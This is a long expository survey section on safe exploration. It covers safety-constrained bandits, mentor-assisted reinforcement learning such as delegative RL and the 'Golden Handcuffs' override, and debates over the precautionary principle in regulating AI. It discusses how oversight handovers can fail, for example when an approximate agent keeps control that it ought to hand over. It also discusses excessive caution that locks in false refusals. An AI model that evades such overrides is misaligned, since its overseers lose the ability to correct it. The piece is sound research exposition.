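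The filter consists of three neural networks. The first encodes each applicant as a list of numbers, and the second predicts repayment from that encoding. The third uses the encoding to classify the person as a past borrower or a new applicant, while training pushes the encoder to make this impossible. Many past borrowers repaid their loans, because the lender selected them. Since the two groups' encodings are nearly indistinguishable, the filter predicts repayment for about the same share of each, which makes it optimistic about new applicants.

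On the income dataset, 24 percent of incoming cases were good. An ordinary classifier found 59 percent of these, and 78 percent of the cases it accepted were good. The filter found 83 percent of the good cases, but only 31 percent of those it flagged were good. Using the filter alone to approve loans would mean accepting mostly bad applicants, so AdOpt uses it only to nominate applicants whom the ordinary model has rejected. PLOT's retraining step then determines which of them to accept.

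Gal and colleagues ran each method 25 times on four datasets, including two about credit. AdOpt had lower regret than PLOT on all four, and the differences were too consistent to attribute to chance. They do not report AdOpt's rate of false acceptances, so the evidence that it makes fewer is indirect. The study also weakens the earlier case for PLOT, which had beaten NeuralUCB on the digits when the data were sampled one way but only tied with it when they were sampled five ways.

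### When the safety limit is also unknown

So far, a bad decision has only cost the lender money. But in many problems, reward and safety are separate quantities, and both are unknown. A doctor who tries a new drug combination, for example, is uncertain about both its benefits and its side effects, and can be optimistic about the benefits without being optimistic about the side effects.

In *Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints*, Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues (2020) combine optimism about reward with pessimism about harm in an algorithm called OPLB. It estimates the highest plausible reward and the highest plausible harm of each action, then chooses a policy (a probability for each action) whose average harm is within the limit even on the pessimistic estimate.

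Suppose the limit is 0.4 and the standard treatment has a known harm of 0. A new treatment has an estimated harm of 0.3 with a margin of 0.2, so its harm could be as high as 0.5. OPLB could not give it to everyone, but it could give it to a randomly chosen 80 percent of patients, because the average harm would then be at most 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Once the results had cut the margin to 0.1, OPLB could give the new treatment to everyone.

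Mixing keeps producing data on the new treatment as long as the known treatment leaves some slack below the limit. If the known treatment caused a harm of 0.39, only about 9 percent of patients could receive the new one at first. With no slack, nobody could receive it, and there would be no new data for revising the limit. The bound on OPLB's regret is therefore inversely proportional to the slack, and it grows with the square root of the number of rounds *T*. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid higher regret when the slack is small.

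*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) extends the combination to tasks with many steps, such as driving. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on old data. Before each new action, SOOPER adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further harm from taking that action and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the total is below the budget, SOOPER takes the action, and otherwise the cautious policy takes over.

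With a budget of 10, for example, a pessimistic estimate of 5 for later harm would let SOOPER take an action if the harm so far was 4, but would trigger the handover if it was 6. SOOPER plans its actions in a learned model of the world, with a bonus for reaching uncertain situations. In the model, a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and SOOPER then receives only the reward that policy is guaranteed to get. It therefore learns to find better routes that do not trigger the handover. As data accumulate, the estimates of harm become less pessimistic and handovers become rarer.

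Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected harm stays within the budget in every episode and regret is sublinear. The proof requires a cautious policy that is actually safe, a model whose margins of error are correct, and known limits on how sharply the system's behavior can vary. Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody could supply this last kind of knowledge for SafeOpt. In practice, SOOPER estimates its uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree. It stayed within the budget in all five simulated tasks that began with a policy trained on slightly wrong physics. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to avoid three tires, it roughly doubled the cautious policy's reward without exceeding the budget.

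### Optimism about safety as well

The DOSLB algorithm in *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) permits any action that might be safe given the data so far, and picks the one with the highest plausible reward. It doesn't need a known safe action to start from. It assumes that rewards and harms are linear, so doubling every dose doubles every effect.

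They first prove that anyone who doesn't know the highest safe dose risks either losing some benefit or causing too many side effects. Suppose a drug's benefit equals its dose, and its side effects are either 0.45 or 0.55 times the dose. The limit on side effects is 0.25, so the highest safe dose is either 0.556 or 0.455. A dose of 0.5 is too low in the first case, and in the second its side effects exceed the limit by 0.025. Any other dose is also wrong in at least one of the cases. If measurements are noisy, a doctor may need a hundred patients or more to find out which case is true.

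If the two possibilities are closer together, each mistake is smaller but lasts longer. When they differ by about 1/√*T*, the doctor cannot tell them apart within *T* patients, and the mistakes add up to about *T* × 1/√*T*, or √*T*. No algorithm can therefore guarantee that both lost benefit and excess harm will grow more slowly than √*T*. OPLB accepts the loss in benefit and DOSLB the excess harm:

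| Algorithm | Attitude to safety | Growth of regret | Violations of the limit | Needed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPLB | Pessimistic | √*T*, and faster with less slack | None on average in any round, with high probability | An action known to be safe, with slack |
| SOOPER | Pessimistic | Sublinear in the number of episodes | None on average in any episode, with high probability | A safe policy, a calibrated model and limits on how sharply the system can vary |
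| DOSLB | Optimistic | (log *T*)² | Total excess grows as √*T* | No safe action |

The growth rates describe long runs, and over shorter runs the gap between them is much smaller. Ignoring constants, √*T* is 1,000 and (log *T*)² is about 190 for a million rounds, but for ten thousand rounds they are 100 and about 85.

In a simulation of ten thousand rounds, Chen and colleagues compared DOSLB with an algorithm that was pessimistic about safety. The pessimistic algorithm never broke the limit, but it earned over 7,000 units less than the best safe action would have, or about 0.7 less per round when that action earned 2. DOSLB had almost no shortfall, but it exceeded the limit by about 800 units in total, or 0.08 per round against a limit of 0.5. Which algorithm is better depends on how much a unit of harm matters compared with a unit of reward.

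Chen and colleagues argue that real limits often allow some tolerance, because a side effect slightly above the limit does a patient little more harm than one slightly below it. If only the excess beyond a fixed tolerance counts, DOSLB's total violation also grows as (log *T*)². This argument suits limits where harm increases gradually, but not a limit set just below the dose at which an organ fails.

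### Changing the level of caution over time

Chen and colleagues leave open whether a learner could start out optimistic about everything, learn quickly but less safely, and then become pessimistic. Two proposals from 2026 conflict less than some readers have suggested by saying they recommend opposite sequences.

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that starts cautiously and becomes less cautious over time. The agent has a range of plausible values for each action's outcome and judges the action by one percentile of that range. The 10th percentile makes it pessimistic and the 90th makes it optimistic.

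An agent that judges each action by a fixed low percentile of its estimated value can get stuck avoiding an action. For a normal distribution, the 10th percentile is about 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. This gap is the penalty for uncertainty, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of trials. If a single trial has a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.26 after 25 trials and 0.026 after 2,500. An action that the agent avoids gets no more trials, so its penalty stays the same. Song and colleagues warn that a fixed conservative attitude "can later hinder the exploration" the agent needs.

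They therefore raise the percentile each time the agent revises its plan, and raise it more for actions the agent has tried less than average. With a sensitivity of 1 and a floor at the 10th percentile, their formula assigns an action with an average number of trials the 10th percentile at the tenth revision, the 47th at the hundredth and the 76th at the thousandth. An action with a fifth as many trials gets the 89th percentile at the hundredth revision. They prove that regret, averaged over the agent's prior, grows roughly as √*T*.

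*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) changes how a neural network learns a policy. Ordinary training calculates which small change to the network's parameters would most improve performance, then makes that change. SHAPO first shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that worsens performance, calculates the best change from there, and applies it to the original parameters. In a simplified case, this gives rare unsafe actions more influence on the policy and rare safe actions less.

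The shift in SHAPO implies little pessimism at first and more as data accumulates. More data should make the network's parameters less uncertain, so a shift of the same size represents a less likely error. For a shift setting of 0.005, the formula gives an implied pessimism at the 16th percentile after 100 independent observations and at about the 2nd percentile after 400.

But Mani and colleagues kept the shift constant because it was simple and the effective amount of data was hard to estimate. They also tested a version with a fixed percentile, whose shift shrank over time. Both versions did better than the unmodified algorithm, so the experiments do not show that the improvement came from increasing pessimism.

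Relaxing caution over time makes sense when a learner acts in the real world from the start and its early estimates are its worst. Early caution protects it from acting on a few misleading results, and later optimism lets it reconsider the options it avoided. Song and colleagues distinguish this from safe exploration. In their setting, the danger comes from poor estimates and fades as data accumulate. A trap stays just as dangerous however much data the learner has, and their schedule would eventually make a rarely tried trap look attractive.

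Becoming stricter over time makes sense when mistakes do little harm early on but serious harm later. For example, a robot can crash in a simulator before it runs on real hardware. Information gained early can also be used for longer, as in Klenske and Hennig's control problem.

### What optimism can cost

A learner can correct a false acceptance only if it survives the consequences. A small lender that risked its entire capital on one loan could be ruined by a single default, even if the loan had a high upper confidence bound. SOOPER's guarantee assumes that the system resets after each episode, and Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets as an open problem.

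Slow feedback also makes optimism more expensive. PLOT assumes the lender learns each outcome immediately. Suppose instead a loan takes a year to succeed or fail, and a thousand job-changers apply each year. The lender in the first example would make about 1,150 loans before it had the 150 results it needed to stop. If the group repaid only 40 percent of the time, the lender would lose about 230 units instead of 30, and a thousand loans would still be outstanding when it stopped.

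The people harmed by an experiment may not be the ones who chose to run it. The lender's regret includes its own losses but not the damage a default does to a borrower's finances. In a drug trial run by DOSLB, patients would receive doses above the limit so that the algorithm could find the best dose for later patients. OPLB keeps only the average within the limit, so in the earlier example, the four patients in five who received the new treatment could each suffer a harm of 0.5, and the unharmed fifth patient would bring the average down to 0.4. A low total does not show that those patients agreed to the risk.

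Finally, the range of plausible outcomes may be wrong because it depends on the model. Suppose doses of 1 and 2 reliably produce side effects of 0.1 and 0.2, and the limit is 0.45. A linear model predicts 0.4 for a dose of 4, with little uncertainty if the data are plentiful. If an organ fails at any dose above 3, OPLB and DOSLB could both allow the dose of 4, and the first evidence of the error would be organ failure in the patients who took it. OPLB's pessimism about safety would not prevent this, because its estimate is based only on the worst straight line that fits the data.

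## Asking a better-informed supervisor

A doctor who knew that the organ in the last example fails at doses above 3 could have stopped the dose of 4 before any patient took it. A learner that can consult such a person, called a mentor, doesn't have to choose between refusing forever and running a dangerous test. The second condition for a lock is that no other source supplies the missing outcomes. A mentor can supply them, because the learner sees the result when the mentor takes an action the learner has been avoiding. The mentor's willingness to take the action is also evidence that it is safe.

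### Learning from the mentor's choices

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) proved a regret bound for an agent that faces traps but has a mentor. In each round, the agent either acts or lets the mentor act. When the mentor acts, the agent sees the action and its result.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves in it. Under every hypothesis, the mentor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it takes an action that is best in the long run with probability above *ε*. The mentor can otherwise be mediocre. For example, a mentor who picks at random can qualify if the choice is between harmless slot machines.

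The agent repeats these steps:

1. Draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, and plan to follow the best policy under that hypothesis for a fixed number of rounds.
2. Before each action, check whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take it.
3. If none does, take the action. Otherwise, hand the round to the mentor.
4. Update the probabilities, and discard any hypothesis that falls below a threshold *η*.

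The agent that fears its left arm starts with even odds on two hypotheses. Under one, lifting the arm is harmless and slightly beneficial, and the mentor lifts its own in 20 percent of rounds. Under the other, lifting the arm leads to hell, so the mentor never does it. The agent discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below 1 percent.

A single lift by the mentor refutes the second hypothesis, and the agent can lift its arm from then on. Each time the mentor leaves the arm down, the odds of the first hypothesis fall by a fifth. After 21 such rounds, its probability is below 1 percent and the agent discards it, so the agent hands over at most 21 times. If lifting the arm is harmless, the chance that the mentor never does so in 21 rounds is 0.8²¹, or about 0.9 percent. In that case the agent would keep its arm down forever, so a small risk of a lock remains.

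The agent hands over only when the mentor's choice will be informative, which keeps the number of handovers small. Kosoy proves that the expected information from each handover is at least proportional to *ηε*. With *N* equally likely hypotheses, the agent's initial uncertainty is ln *N*, so the expected number of handovers is at most proportional to ln *N*/(*ηε*). A lower threshold allows more handovers but makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis. With suitable settings, a planning horizon 10,000 times longer raises the bound on handovers only tenfold and cuts the bound on average regret to a tenth.

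The agent can eventually do much better than its mentor, because it needs the mentor only to show which actions are safe and works out for itself which are best. But the proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that one of the hypotheses is true.

### How often a learner must ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the list of hypotheses with an assumption called local generalization. Under this assumption, an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the action the mentor would choose there. The difference in safety is at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations.

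In each round, the agent either acts or asks the mentor what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of getting through the whole run without one is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's. The agent never sees the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

Their first result is that if the share of rounds in which an algorithm asks the mentor goes to zero, the algorithm's worst-case regret goes to 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, then, the algorithm is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

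To see why, suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, and knowing which one doesn't help identify the safe action in any other section. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and most dangerous in the middle. With *L* equal to 1, the wrong action's average risk is 1 in 40,000.

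An agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds leaves at least 9,000 sections unexamined and guesses wrong in about half of them. Each guess adds little risk, but over the full run the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to about 1 in 77,000. Asking once in every section would have made it safe. But in a longer run the sections can be narrower and more numerous, and an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds will eventually leave most of them unexamined.

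The second result is that both regret and the rate of asking go to zero if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class has a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. Suppose a surgeon operates on every tumor above some fixed size. The class of such policies, one for each cutoff, has a VC dimension of 1, because none of them operates on the smaller of two tumors but not the larger. In the 10,000-section example the dimension is 10,000, and it grows without limit in longer runs. When simplicity is measured by VC dimension, the theorem also requires that situations not be too concentrated in any small region.

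The algorithm that achieves this gives each candidate policy a weight and usually follows one drawn according to the weights. It keeps mistakes rare by querying the mentor at random times and lowering the weight of policies that disagree with the answers. To keep each mistake small, it also queries the mentor before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action.

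### Earning rewards without a reset

An agent could avoid catastrophe and still accomplish little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) adds rewards, infinitely many possible states, and actions with permanent effects, and nobody resets the agent after a mistake.

The 2025 definition of regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Some other definitions compare them only from the agent's current position, so, like asymptotic optimality, they don't penalize an agent for already being in a trap. Under the 2025 definition, if the agent goes to hell while the mentor would have gone to heaven, every later round adds to the agent's regret.

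The main new step derives a reward guarantee from a safety guarantee. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that its total extra risk over *T* rounds is at most *R* for any dangers that respect local generalization. Plaut and colleagues prove that its total reward falls short of the mentor's by at most (*T* + 1)*R*. If *R* is 0.01 and the run has 1,000 rounds with a maximum reward of 1 each, the shortfall is at most about 10. Since *R* goes to zero as runs get longer, so do the average shortfall per round and the rate of asking.

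The share of rounds with a question can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants, its bound is *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. With one feature, the bound is about 3 percent for a million rounds. With ten, it is 53 percent for a million rounds and 39 percent for a billion. The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of how far a new situation is from earlier ones, and no current method provides one.

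### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) starts from AIXI, an idealized agent that considers every computable environment. The agent's actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior also allows a large negative reward, −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from a novel plan and much to lose.

An override then has a mentor choose the next action whenever the agent's best plan has a predicted value of −1 or less. If *L* is 999, a 0.2 percent chance of receiving −999 forever is enough to trigger the override, because even a reward of 1 in every other case would leave an expected value of −1. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent also feared an imaginary hell, but it had no mentor to choose actions for it.

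The agent also lets a randomly chosen mentor take over at random times, to learn from strategies it would not have tried. A takeover starts at step *t* with probability *t*^(−1/3), and later takeovers last longer.

The capability theorem shows that in all but roughly *T*^(2/3) of the first *T* steps, the agent's expected future reward is close to or better than that of the best mentor starting from the same position. For a million steps, *T*^(2/3) is 10,000, but the theorem leaves out constants that could make the real number much larger.

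The safety theorem covers any event that a short computer program can recognize. If *L* is large enough, the agent's own planning never causes such an event before a mentor has caused it. This is because the prior includes environments that match everything so far but give −*L* forever once the event occurs, so the agent's experience can't rule them out. The shorter the program, the more probability these environments get. Each extra bit in the program doubles the *L* required.

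Mentors gradually lift the restriction by example. If *L* is 1,000 times the required value, the theorem guarantees that the agent won't cause any of the first 36 occurrences of an event. After mentors have caused 36, the agent may cause the next.

AIXI is not computable, so any real version would need an approximate predictor. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, finds that an approximate agent will make the same decision as the ideal agent about handing over only if the predicted value is far enough from the threshold. If the correct value is −1.1 and the prediction is 0.2 too high, the agent predicts −0.9 and keeps control. Raising the threshold to −0.8 would prevent this error, but it would also cause extra handovers. The error may be much larger in situations that were rare in training, and a planner tends to steer toward situations its model overrates.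 Suwandi also gives a counterexample showing that an agent can hand over at the right times and still not avoid the same events as the ideal agent.

### When the mentor is too cautious

A mentor can pass its own untested limits on to the agent. Suppose lifting the arm is harmless, but Kosoy's mentor has an unfounded fear of it and never tries. After 21 handovers, the agent concludes that lifting the arm is dangerous. It treats the mentor's habit as evidence about the world because it assumes, in all its hypotheses, that the mentor sometimes acts optimally. A mentor who tried the best action even 1 percent of the time would satisfy this assumption if *ε* were below 1 percent, but the agent would then have to ask more often.

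The algorithms of Plaut and his co-authors are more exposed to this problem. They learn only from the mentor's answers and never from rewards, so they cannot discover that the mentor is too strict. Their guarantees would hold even if the mentor were too strict, because they measure regret against the mentor. At the South African lender, an algorithm that learned from the loan officers' usual decisions would have learned to reject the marginal applicants too.

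Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent blocks good novelties along with bad ones. If a result requires abilities that no mentor has, and a short program can recognize it, the agent may never achieve it. They suggest more capable or adventurous mentors, provided that someone can verify that these are safe. A group of mentors with different habits would also help, since only one of them has to try an action for the agent to see the result. But the safety theorem depends on every mentor, so each one added to reduce excessive caution could also cause a disaster.

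### When the mentor does not know either

The mentor may understand an unfamiliar situation no better than the learner. In an earlier post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy concedes that the main theorem in effect assumes, unrealistically, that the mentor knows the true environment. Kosoy replies that no method could remove the need for such knowledge, because without it the agent could face a version of the Heaven or Hell problem. The designer's initial knowledge therefore limits what any agent can guarantee.

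Kosoy proposes the more modest goal of doing as well as possible according to the mentor's beliefs. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that an agent can approach this goal if it assumes those beliefs are well calibrated, so that things the mentor considers 2 percent likely turn out to be true 2 percent of the time. But if the mentor has even a slight fear that lifting the arm leads to hell, the agent may keep its arm down, just as it would if the fear were its own.

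A mentor who is wrong can leave a learner worse off than having no mentor. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) simulated learners who received data from flawed experts. The data did not reduce a learner's regret when the expert effectively chose at random. An adversarial expert who rarely chose well increased the learner's regret by convincing the learner that it was in a different world.

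In a forum discussion of Kosoy's research, a critic asked where a mentor who avoids every catastrophe would come from. A person who acts sensibly alone may not do so when taking over halfway through an AI system's plan. If the system is building a nuclear reactor and hands control to someone who doesn't understand reactors, that person's next action may be unsafe. Ebtekar and Cohen note a similar difficulty, since their mentors inherit situations that other policies created.

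Kosoy agreed that this was a problem and suggested that the mentor keep a diary of its reasoning. A mentor would not build a reactor without first reading an explanation of how it works, so an agent that learned from the mentor would write the explanation before building one. The critic replied that this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy accepted the comparison but argued that transparency would arise from the learning process, without a separate technique. The suggestion was informal, and Kosoy hoped to develop it into a proper analysis.

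Plaut and colleagues are stricter about high-stakes uses. They write that it may be better to avoid the application altogether if there is no mentor who is almost always safe.

### The demand for supervision

Even a good mentor has limited time. Liaw and Plaut point out that giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows, and that a system may have to act safely before help arrives.

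The guarantees that the agent's need for help will fade apply to very long runs. If the agent in Golden Handcuffs values each step's reward at 0.99 times the previous one's, Ebtekar and Cohen's formulas imply that random mentor periods would still take up about 70 percent of its time around step one million, 26 percent around step one billion and 4 percent around step one trillion. The safety override adds to this. The expected number of times it triggers is finite however long the agent runs, but the proven upper limit on that number is about 7 million if *L* is 1,000 and the true environment has a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

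These figures come from formulas and upper limits designed to cover very general environments, so a practical system might need far less help. Records of past human decisions could also replace many of the questions. Plaut and colleagues' agent starts with no data and has to ask about every region it encounters, and they expect an initial dataset could greatly reduce how often it asks. But such records cover only what people have already tried. For an action that everyone has avoided, the learner would still need a mentor willing to take it.

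## Whether precaution preserves or destroys the chance to learn

When nobody has tried a new chemical or technology, a government has no one with experience to show that it is safe. Under the precautionary principle, the government should guard against serious harm before the evidence is complete. Economists have argued in support of this principle that holding back keeps a choice open until better information arrives. Their argument depends on where that information comes from.

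### The value of waiting

Suppose an activity is safe with probability 0.7 and harmful with probability 0.3. Allowing it is worth +10 if it is safe and −30 if it is harmful, and the harm is irreversible. Allowing it now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, and a permanent ban is worth 0. But if scientists will soon find out whether it is safe, whatever the government does, the government can wait and allow it only if it is, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

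Arrow and Fisher developed this reasoning in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) for decisions such as whether to build on wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Economists call the extra value of being able to act on later information quasi-option value. In the example it is the full 7, because a government that expected to learn nothing could do no better than 0. If the activity were safe with probability 0.8, allowing it outright would be worth +2 and waiting would be worth 8, so the quasi-option value would be 6, and a government that ignored the prospect of learning would allow the activity too soon.

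Irreversible harm does not always justify waiting, because delay also means losing what the activity would have yielded in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the original theory did not include the claim that it does. In the first example, acting now earns the activity's yield during the delay, followed by −2 on average, while waiting earns 7. Acting now is therefore better if the yield during the delay is more than 9.

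Larry Epstein proved in 1980 that the prospect of more information strengthens the incentive to stay flexible. But *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that this prospect does not always justify cutting exposure now. In its model, people consume a good that may turn out to be toxic, the damage depends on how much they consume over two periods, and researchers study the toxicity in between. Better research lets society adjust later, which is a reason to cut consumption less today, but a society that plans to adjust also carries more risk into the second period, which is a reason to cut it more.

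The balance depends on people's risk aversion, which is how much they dislike uncertainty, and their prudence, which is how strongly uncertainty about the future makes them save. Gollier and colleagues prove that the prospect of research justifies cutting consumption earlier only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion. In one standard family of preferences, prudence is 1 + 1/*γ* times risk aversion, where *γ* measures risk aversion relative to wealth. When *γ* is 0.5, the ratio is 3, so society should cut consumption early. When *γ* is 2, the ratio is 1.5, and the prospect of research is a reason to consume more now. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

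### When only the activity reveals the truth

These arguments for waiting depend on knowledge arriving whether or not anyone carries out the activity. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning. Under dependent learning, the activity produces the information, which strengthens the case for allowing some of the activity. A. Myrick Freeman made this point in 1984, as did Miller and Lad independently.

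If the government in the example can find out whether the activity is harmful only by allowing it, waiting teaches it nothing. The probability of harm stays at 0.3, so allowing the activity outright is still worth −2 and the ban is still worth 0, however long the government waits. There is a 70 percent chance that the activity is harmless. In that case the ban is a false rejection, and it is self-locking because it blocks the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

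A small trial, at one-twentieth of full scale, can change the result. It loses 0.1 on average. If it reveals whether the activity is safe, the government can then allow the activity only if it is safe, which is worth 7 on average. The trial is therefore worth 6.9, almost as much as free information.

That calculation assumes that a smaller trial does less harm. Suppose instead that the activity is releasing an organism that could spread from a single site. A trial then gains 0.5 if the organism is safe but still loses 30 if it is harmful, for an average of −8.65. Adding the 7 from what the government learns gives −1.65, so the ban is better.

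Between these extremes, the trial is worth running if it would do less than about 82 percent of the full harm. The threshold is high because the information is so valuable in this example. It would be lower if the full harm were greater, and an average is a poor guide if the harm would be impossible to recover from.

A trial may also miss the harm. Suppose a trial at one-twentieth scale has only a one-in-twenty chance of exposing a real danger. If nothing goes wrong, the probability of harm falls only from 30 to about 29 percent. The government should still refuse full permission, so the trial has an expected loss of 0.1 and does not change the decision. The trial is worth running only if its chance of exposing a real danger is at least 23 percent. If that chance is 50 percent, the trial is worth 2.4.

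Fisher and Hanemann accept the logic of dependent learning but doubt that it applies to most environmental decisions. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a site holds enough oil, but biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. Fisher and Hanemann think uncertainty about environmental costs is usually more like the forest example, so research can resolve it while the limit stays in place.

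### The same dispute over AI

Recent economic models of how fast society should adopt AI make opposite assumptions about learning. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a technology that raises economic growth but may cause a disaster, after which some industries cannot stop using it. In the paper's main numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is dangerous is 20 percent, and half the industries using it could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises annual growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, but almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 percent, because a more capable technology can also do more damage.

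In this model, the probability of danger falls as time passes without a disaster, from 20 percent to about 3 percent after 40 years, even if nobody uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption "mostly for simplicity", though they also argue that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is in full use. They acknowledge that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

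Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only through use. The model has two periods, and the chance of detecting a real harm in the first equals that period's adoption as a share of full adoption. Suppose each period of full adoption is worth +10 or −30, as in the earlier example, with a 30 percent chance of harm, and second-period results count for 0.9 times as much as first-period ones. If the harm stops when people stop using the technology, full adoption in the first period loses 2 on average but reveals the truth. People then continue only if the technology is harmless, so the second period adds 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 on average, for a total of 4.3. Full adoption in the first period is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below about 39 percent, compared with 25 percent if there were nothing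 to learn.

If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning from it makes an optimistic regulator more cautious but can make a pessimistic one bolder. With the same payoffs and a 27 percent chance of harm, adoption would lose money on average if the regulator learned nothing from it, but with learning, the best first step is to adopt at about 45 percent of full scale. At a 30 percent chance of harm, the best choice is not to start. If the knowledge comes from laboratories instead, learning never speeds up adoption in Gans's model.

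Gans expects laboratory testing to work when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as many drugs and building materials do. It works less well when people change their behavior in response to the product. An early test of AI in schools might show that students lose motivation because teachers can no longer assess them properly, but miss the later benefits of personalized teaching.

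The opinion article *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause in development. But in Gans's model, a test covering 5 percent of users has only a 5 percent chance of exposing a real harm, which is too low to be useful. A good experiment has to detect far more of the danger than it creates, perhaps by monitoring users closely or choosing users among whom problems would appear early.

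### Three objections to precaution

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that societies become safer largely through trial and error, because small mistakes teach people how to avoid large ones. A rule that forbids trials until someone proves them safe therefore removes a main source of safety. *Ethics of Clinical Science in a Public Health Emergency* cites a similar argument by Holm and Harris, who say that requiring proof of safety before introducing any new technology would prevent all scientific advance. In the example, such a rule would block the one-twentieth trial and forgo an expected gain of 6.9. But Wildavsky's argument depends on small mistakes being possible, so it doesn't support releasing the organism that could spread from a single site.

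Sunstein finds the strong version of the precautionary principle paralyzing because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. A ban on an untested drug protects patients from side effects but may leave others to die of the disease. If supporters of the ban also had to prove it was safe, the principle would forbid the ban too.

Sunstein suggests that people think the precautionary principle gives guidance because they notice only some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and tend to assume that nature is benign. In the example, a failed trial would cause a visible loss of 1.5, while a needless ban would forgo an unseen gain of 10. These biases could lead officials to refuse a worthwhile trial.

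Goldstein and Carruth (2003) argue in *Implications of the Precautionary Principle for Environmental Regulation in the United States* that a strict rule can discourage research without forbidding it. Before 1990, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to assess the health risk of a hazardous air pollutant before regulating it, and it listed only eight substances in eighteen years. Congress then listed 189 chemicals and required strict, technology-based controls on industrial sources, regardless of the risk to health. Anyone who wanted a chemical removed from the list had to supply adequate data showing that it was unlikely to cause harm.

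The EPA no longer needed health research to justify the controls, and Goldstein and Carruth found that it funded little. They examined the 136 topics for which its main external grant program made awards between 1995 and 2002. Only the funding for urban air toxics in 1998 and 1999 counted as research on these pollutants, and it mostly concerned environmental justice. They suggest that officials, after the strain of issuing a rule, would rather not discover that they were wrong, and that a limited research budget tends to go to the next problem. The agency also risked missing the best time for a study, because a new rule lets researchers compare people's health before and after exposure falls.

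These figures do not prove that the strict law caused the neglect. The grant program began in 1995, so there is no count from before the law. Other research also continued. Goldstein and Carruth note that 108 of the 189 chemicals were on a separate list for testing under an agreement between the EPA and industry, and that new studies led a government program to classify one of them, butadiene, as a known human carcinogen. The controls did not prevent anyone from gathering evidence, so more funding could have provided the missing evidence without relaxing them.

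### The defenders' reply

Percival (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Precautionary Principle?*, answers that the critics mostly attack a straw man. The Rio Declaration covers only cost-effective measures, a limit the American delegation insisted on. It does not specify how strict a measure should be or require anyone to prove safety before a trial. A 1984 German government report on the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the forerunner of the principle, included research into causes and effects as part of precaution. World Trade Organization rules let members take provisional food safety measures when the evidence is insufficient.

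Percival adds that American regulators have usually reacted to harm, as with lead and asbestos, and have rarely imposed strict rules against purely theoretical dangers. This answers the charge that precaution has halted innovation, but it does not show that the existing strict rules allow for their own correction.

*The precautionary principle* (Bourguignon, 2015), an analysis for the European Parliament, describes a reading between the weak and strong versions, in which uncertainty justifies action but does not require it. Only the strongest reading requires a limit to stay in place until someone proves there is no hazard. Bourguignon reports that most experts do not think the principle requires bans or a reversed burden of proof.

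Some defenders go further and say that precaution includes a duty to learn. *A precautionary public health protection strategy*, on magnetic fields from power lines and childhood leukemia, treats regular review and further research as implicit in the precautionary principle. Such research is realistic for power lines because they already run past homes, and researchers can study the families who live there. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* applies similar reasoning to COVID-19 restrictions. If officials adopt a measure without knowing whether it works, their uncertainty is a reason to study it.

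### Whether review can end a mistaken limit

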